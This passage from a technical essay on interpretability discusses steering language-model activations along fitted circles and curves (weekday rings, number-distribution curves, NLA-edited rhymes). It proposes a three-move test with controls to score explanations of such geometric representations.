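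They measured success by logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens and then converts into probabilities. In early layers, moving the point on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than replacing all five PCA directions. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's logit ended up 2.58 above the original answer's on average, which makes the new answer about 13 times as probable as the original.

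The plane found by clustering SAE latents gave a difference of 2.01 in the same layer. It also worked in layer 6, with a difference of 2.32, whereas the circle fitted to layer 8 had no effect there. This is useful for scoring because a researcher can choose the plane without looking at the task.

They also moved the activation off the circle, to 21 distances from the centre at each of 100 angles, and recorded which answer had the highest logit. They conclude that Mistral encodes the starting day in the angle.

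This is good evidence that a position on the circle is enough to determine the answer, but weaker evidence for the order of the days. Seven points can differ in up to six dimensions, and the fitted map could use five, so the same procedure might also find a ring with the days in scrambled order and steer with it. Running the procedure on a scrambled ring would show how much the calendar order contributes.

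### Following a curve or cutting across it

Bhalla and colleagues moved activations in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B between the average vectors for neighbouring values, with five to ten steps between each pair. For weekdays, they followed the prompt with "What day is it?" and tracked the probabilities of the seven day names. For temperature, they tracked words from "freezing" to "burning". They report that the outputs changed smoothly and predictably, but they give no effect sizes.

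The path consists of straight segments between neighbouring averages. On an ideal weekday ring, it stays at least 0.90 of the radius from the centre, so it is nearly the same as the arc. But the researchers chose which averages to visit and in what order. A path through Tuesday's average should produce "Tuesday" even in a model whose days are in scrambled order.

The choice of starting point also matters on a circle. Bhalla and colleagues describe taking a prompt near the middle of the range and adding the target's offset from the overall average. This works for temperature, where the middle value lies near the average, but no weekday lies near the centre of its ring. Adding Monday's offset to a Thursday prompt would give a point at an angle halfway between the two days, at 0.45 of the ring's radius. The formula for $h'$ avoids this by subtracting the prompt's own offset first.

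In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) compared a straight path with a curved one. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number approximately matched that distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 lay along a curve.

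They then tried to move the predicted mean from 300 to 500. Moving the activation straight towards the average activation for 700 did bring the mean to 500, but it made the predicted distribution much wider than intended. Following the curve kept the width close to 100. That is not very surprising, because they had fitted the curve through the average activations for intermediate means. The failure of the straight path is more informative, because an explanation that puts the mean along a single direction implies that the straight path should work.

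The same comparison would also work for the character-count curve, because steering along both paths might show the bend that a linear-probe score does not measure.

### Steering with an edited explanation

Natural language autoencoders offer a way to get the move from the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's explanation at the line break mentioned rabbits. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. With $\Delta$ as the edited vector minus the original one, they changed the activation at the line break to

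$$h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

At strengths of $\alpha = 0.5$ and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Editing "Monday" to "Thursday" in the text could move a weekday activation in the same way, and the model's answer to a weekday sum would show whether the activation had moved to Thursday. Like reconstruction scoring, this would test the position stated in the text but not a description of the ring. The formula also uses a hand-set length for the push, so it discards the reconstructor's estimate of how far apart the two days are.

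### A test with three moves

The explanations "days in order on a circle" and "seven unordered categories" make different predictions when the activation moves from Monday to Thursday along the shorter arc. The first predicts that the model will pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. The second gives no reason to expect any day in between, so its best prediction is Monday for the first half of the path and Thursday for the second.

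The arc from Monday to Thursday must not depend on Tuesday or Wednesday, the days it is used to predict. One can find the plane and fit a circle using only the other five days, then rotate Monday's point towards Thursday's. The rotation has to use the fitted circle's centre, because the average of only five of the seven days is off-centre.

At each step, the simulator receives the explanation, the two endpoints and the fraction of the path covered, and predicts a day. The table gives the share of the path on which this prediction matches the model's most probable day, assuming an ideal ring and a model that always outputs the day nearest in angle. The order of the scrambled ring is Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday.

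| Explanation | Monday to Thursday | Saturday to Tuesday | Monday to Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring in calendar order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Line from Monday to Sunday | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| Seven unordered categories | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Scrambled ring | 33% | 33% | 50% |

Moving the activation from Monday to Thursday distinguishes the ring from unordered categories, but not from a line. Moving it across the weekend, from Saturday to Tuesday, distinguishes the ring from the line, because the line predicts Friday, Thursday and Wednesday in between, while the ring predicts Sunday and Monday. The scrambled ring places days that are three apart next to each other, so a one-day move is needed to distinguish it from unordered categories. A test should therefore include all 21 pairs of days.

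Weekday sums make the test harder to pass by accident. With the prompt "Two days from Monday is", the answers should be Wednesday, Thursday, Friday and Saturday as the activation moves along the first arc. If the move only made the model more likely to repeat the day at that position, the answers would be Monday to Thursday. Months may work better than weekdays, since Llama 3 8B gets nearly all of the month sums right.

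A straight path from Monday to Thursday is a natural control for the arc, but its angle still passes through Tuesday and Wednesday, and at its midpoint it is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre. A model that reads only the angle would name the same four days on both paths, with Monday lasting for 36% of the straight path and 17% of the arc. The difference should appear in the probabilities. Suppose each day's logit is eight times the activation's projection onto that day's direction, which gives Monday 91% at its own position. Tuesday and Wednesday together then have over 99% of the probability halfway along the arc, compared with 72% halfway along the straight path. The simulator should therefore predict probabilities, and the score should compare them with the model's, for example by using the divergence used in ablation scoring.

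The other control moves the activation the same distance in a random direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose activation vectors have 4,096 entries, a random direction has on average only 0.05% of its squared length in a given plane, so the answer should hardly change. If it changes, pushes of this size disrupt the model whatever their direction. A stricter control would use the difference between two ordinary activations unrelated to weekdays, because the model is more likely to respond to that than to a random direction.

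As with the other scores, the simulator also needs a run without any explanation, since it will probably guess Tuesday and Wednesday anyway.

### When a true explanation fails the test

Moving an activation can give it a value that ordinary text never produces, and the model's response may then be poor evidence of how it normally works. Engels and colleagues tested points out to twice the circle's radius, and even when they stayed on the circle, they replaced the rest of the vector with an average. Sarfati and colleagues note, citing earlier work, that small pushes can have no effect and large ones can break the output. Staying on the arc helps because the move ends where activations from real mentions of Thursday lie, but ordinary text may still produce no activations between the days, as Gupta and colleagues concluded for Llama-3.1-8B.

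But an unusual output doesn't prove that the activation is unnatural. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of their number list from 300 to 700 partway through, the model's prediction also widened, and took about 300 numbers to narrow again. The wide distributions on their straight path might resemble this ordinary uncertainty.

A low score can also mean the shape is there but the model doesn't use it for the task. GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months, but it got only 8 of the 49 weekday sums and 10 of the 144 month sums right, about what guessing would give. We would learn little from moving its activation around the circle, even though "days in order on a circle" is true of its activations. This is a reason to report the coordinate score and the output score separately.

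The intervention may also have been made at the wrong layer or token. In the weekday sums, interventions on the starting day lost their effect at around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies that information to the final token. The rhyme experiment had a similar problem. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did nothing in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where the researchers used a layer that earlier work had linked to planning the rhyme. A null result at one layer and token is therefore weak evidence against an explanation.

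This test already takes a lot of compute, and checking more layers adds to it. With twelve steps on each of three paths, testing the 21 pairs of days takes 756 runs of the model for a single prompt at one layer. A detection test can use stored activations, but here every step needs a new run. That is practical for one known circle in a small model. For an SAE with millions of latents, it would make sense to run the coordinate or distance tests first, since they take less compute, and move activations only for the explanations that pass.
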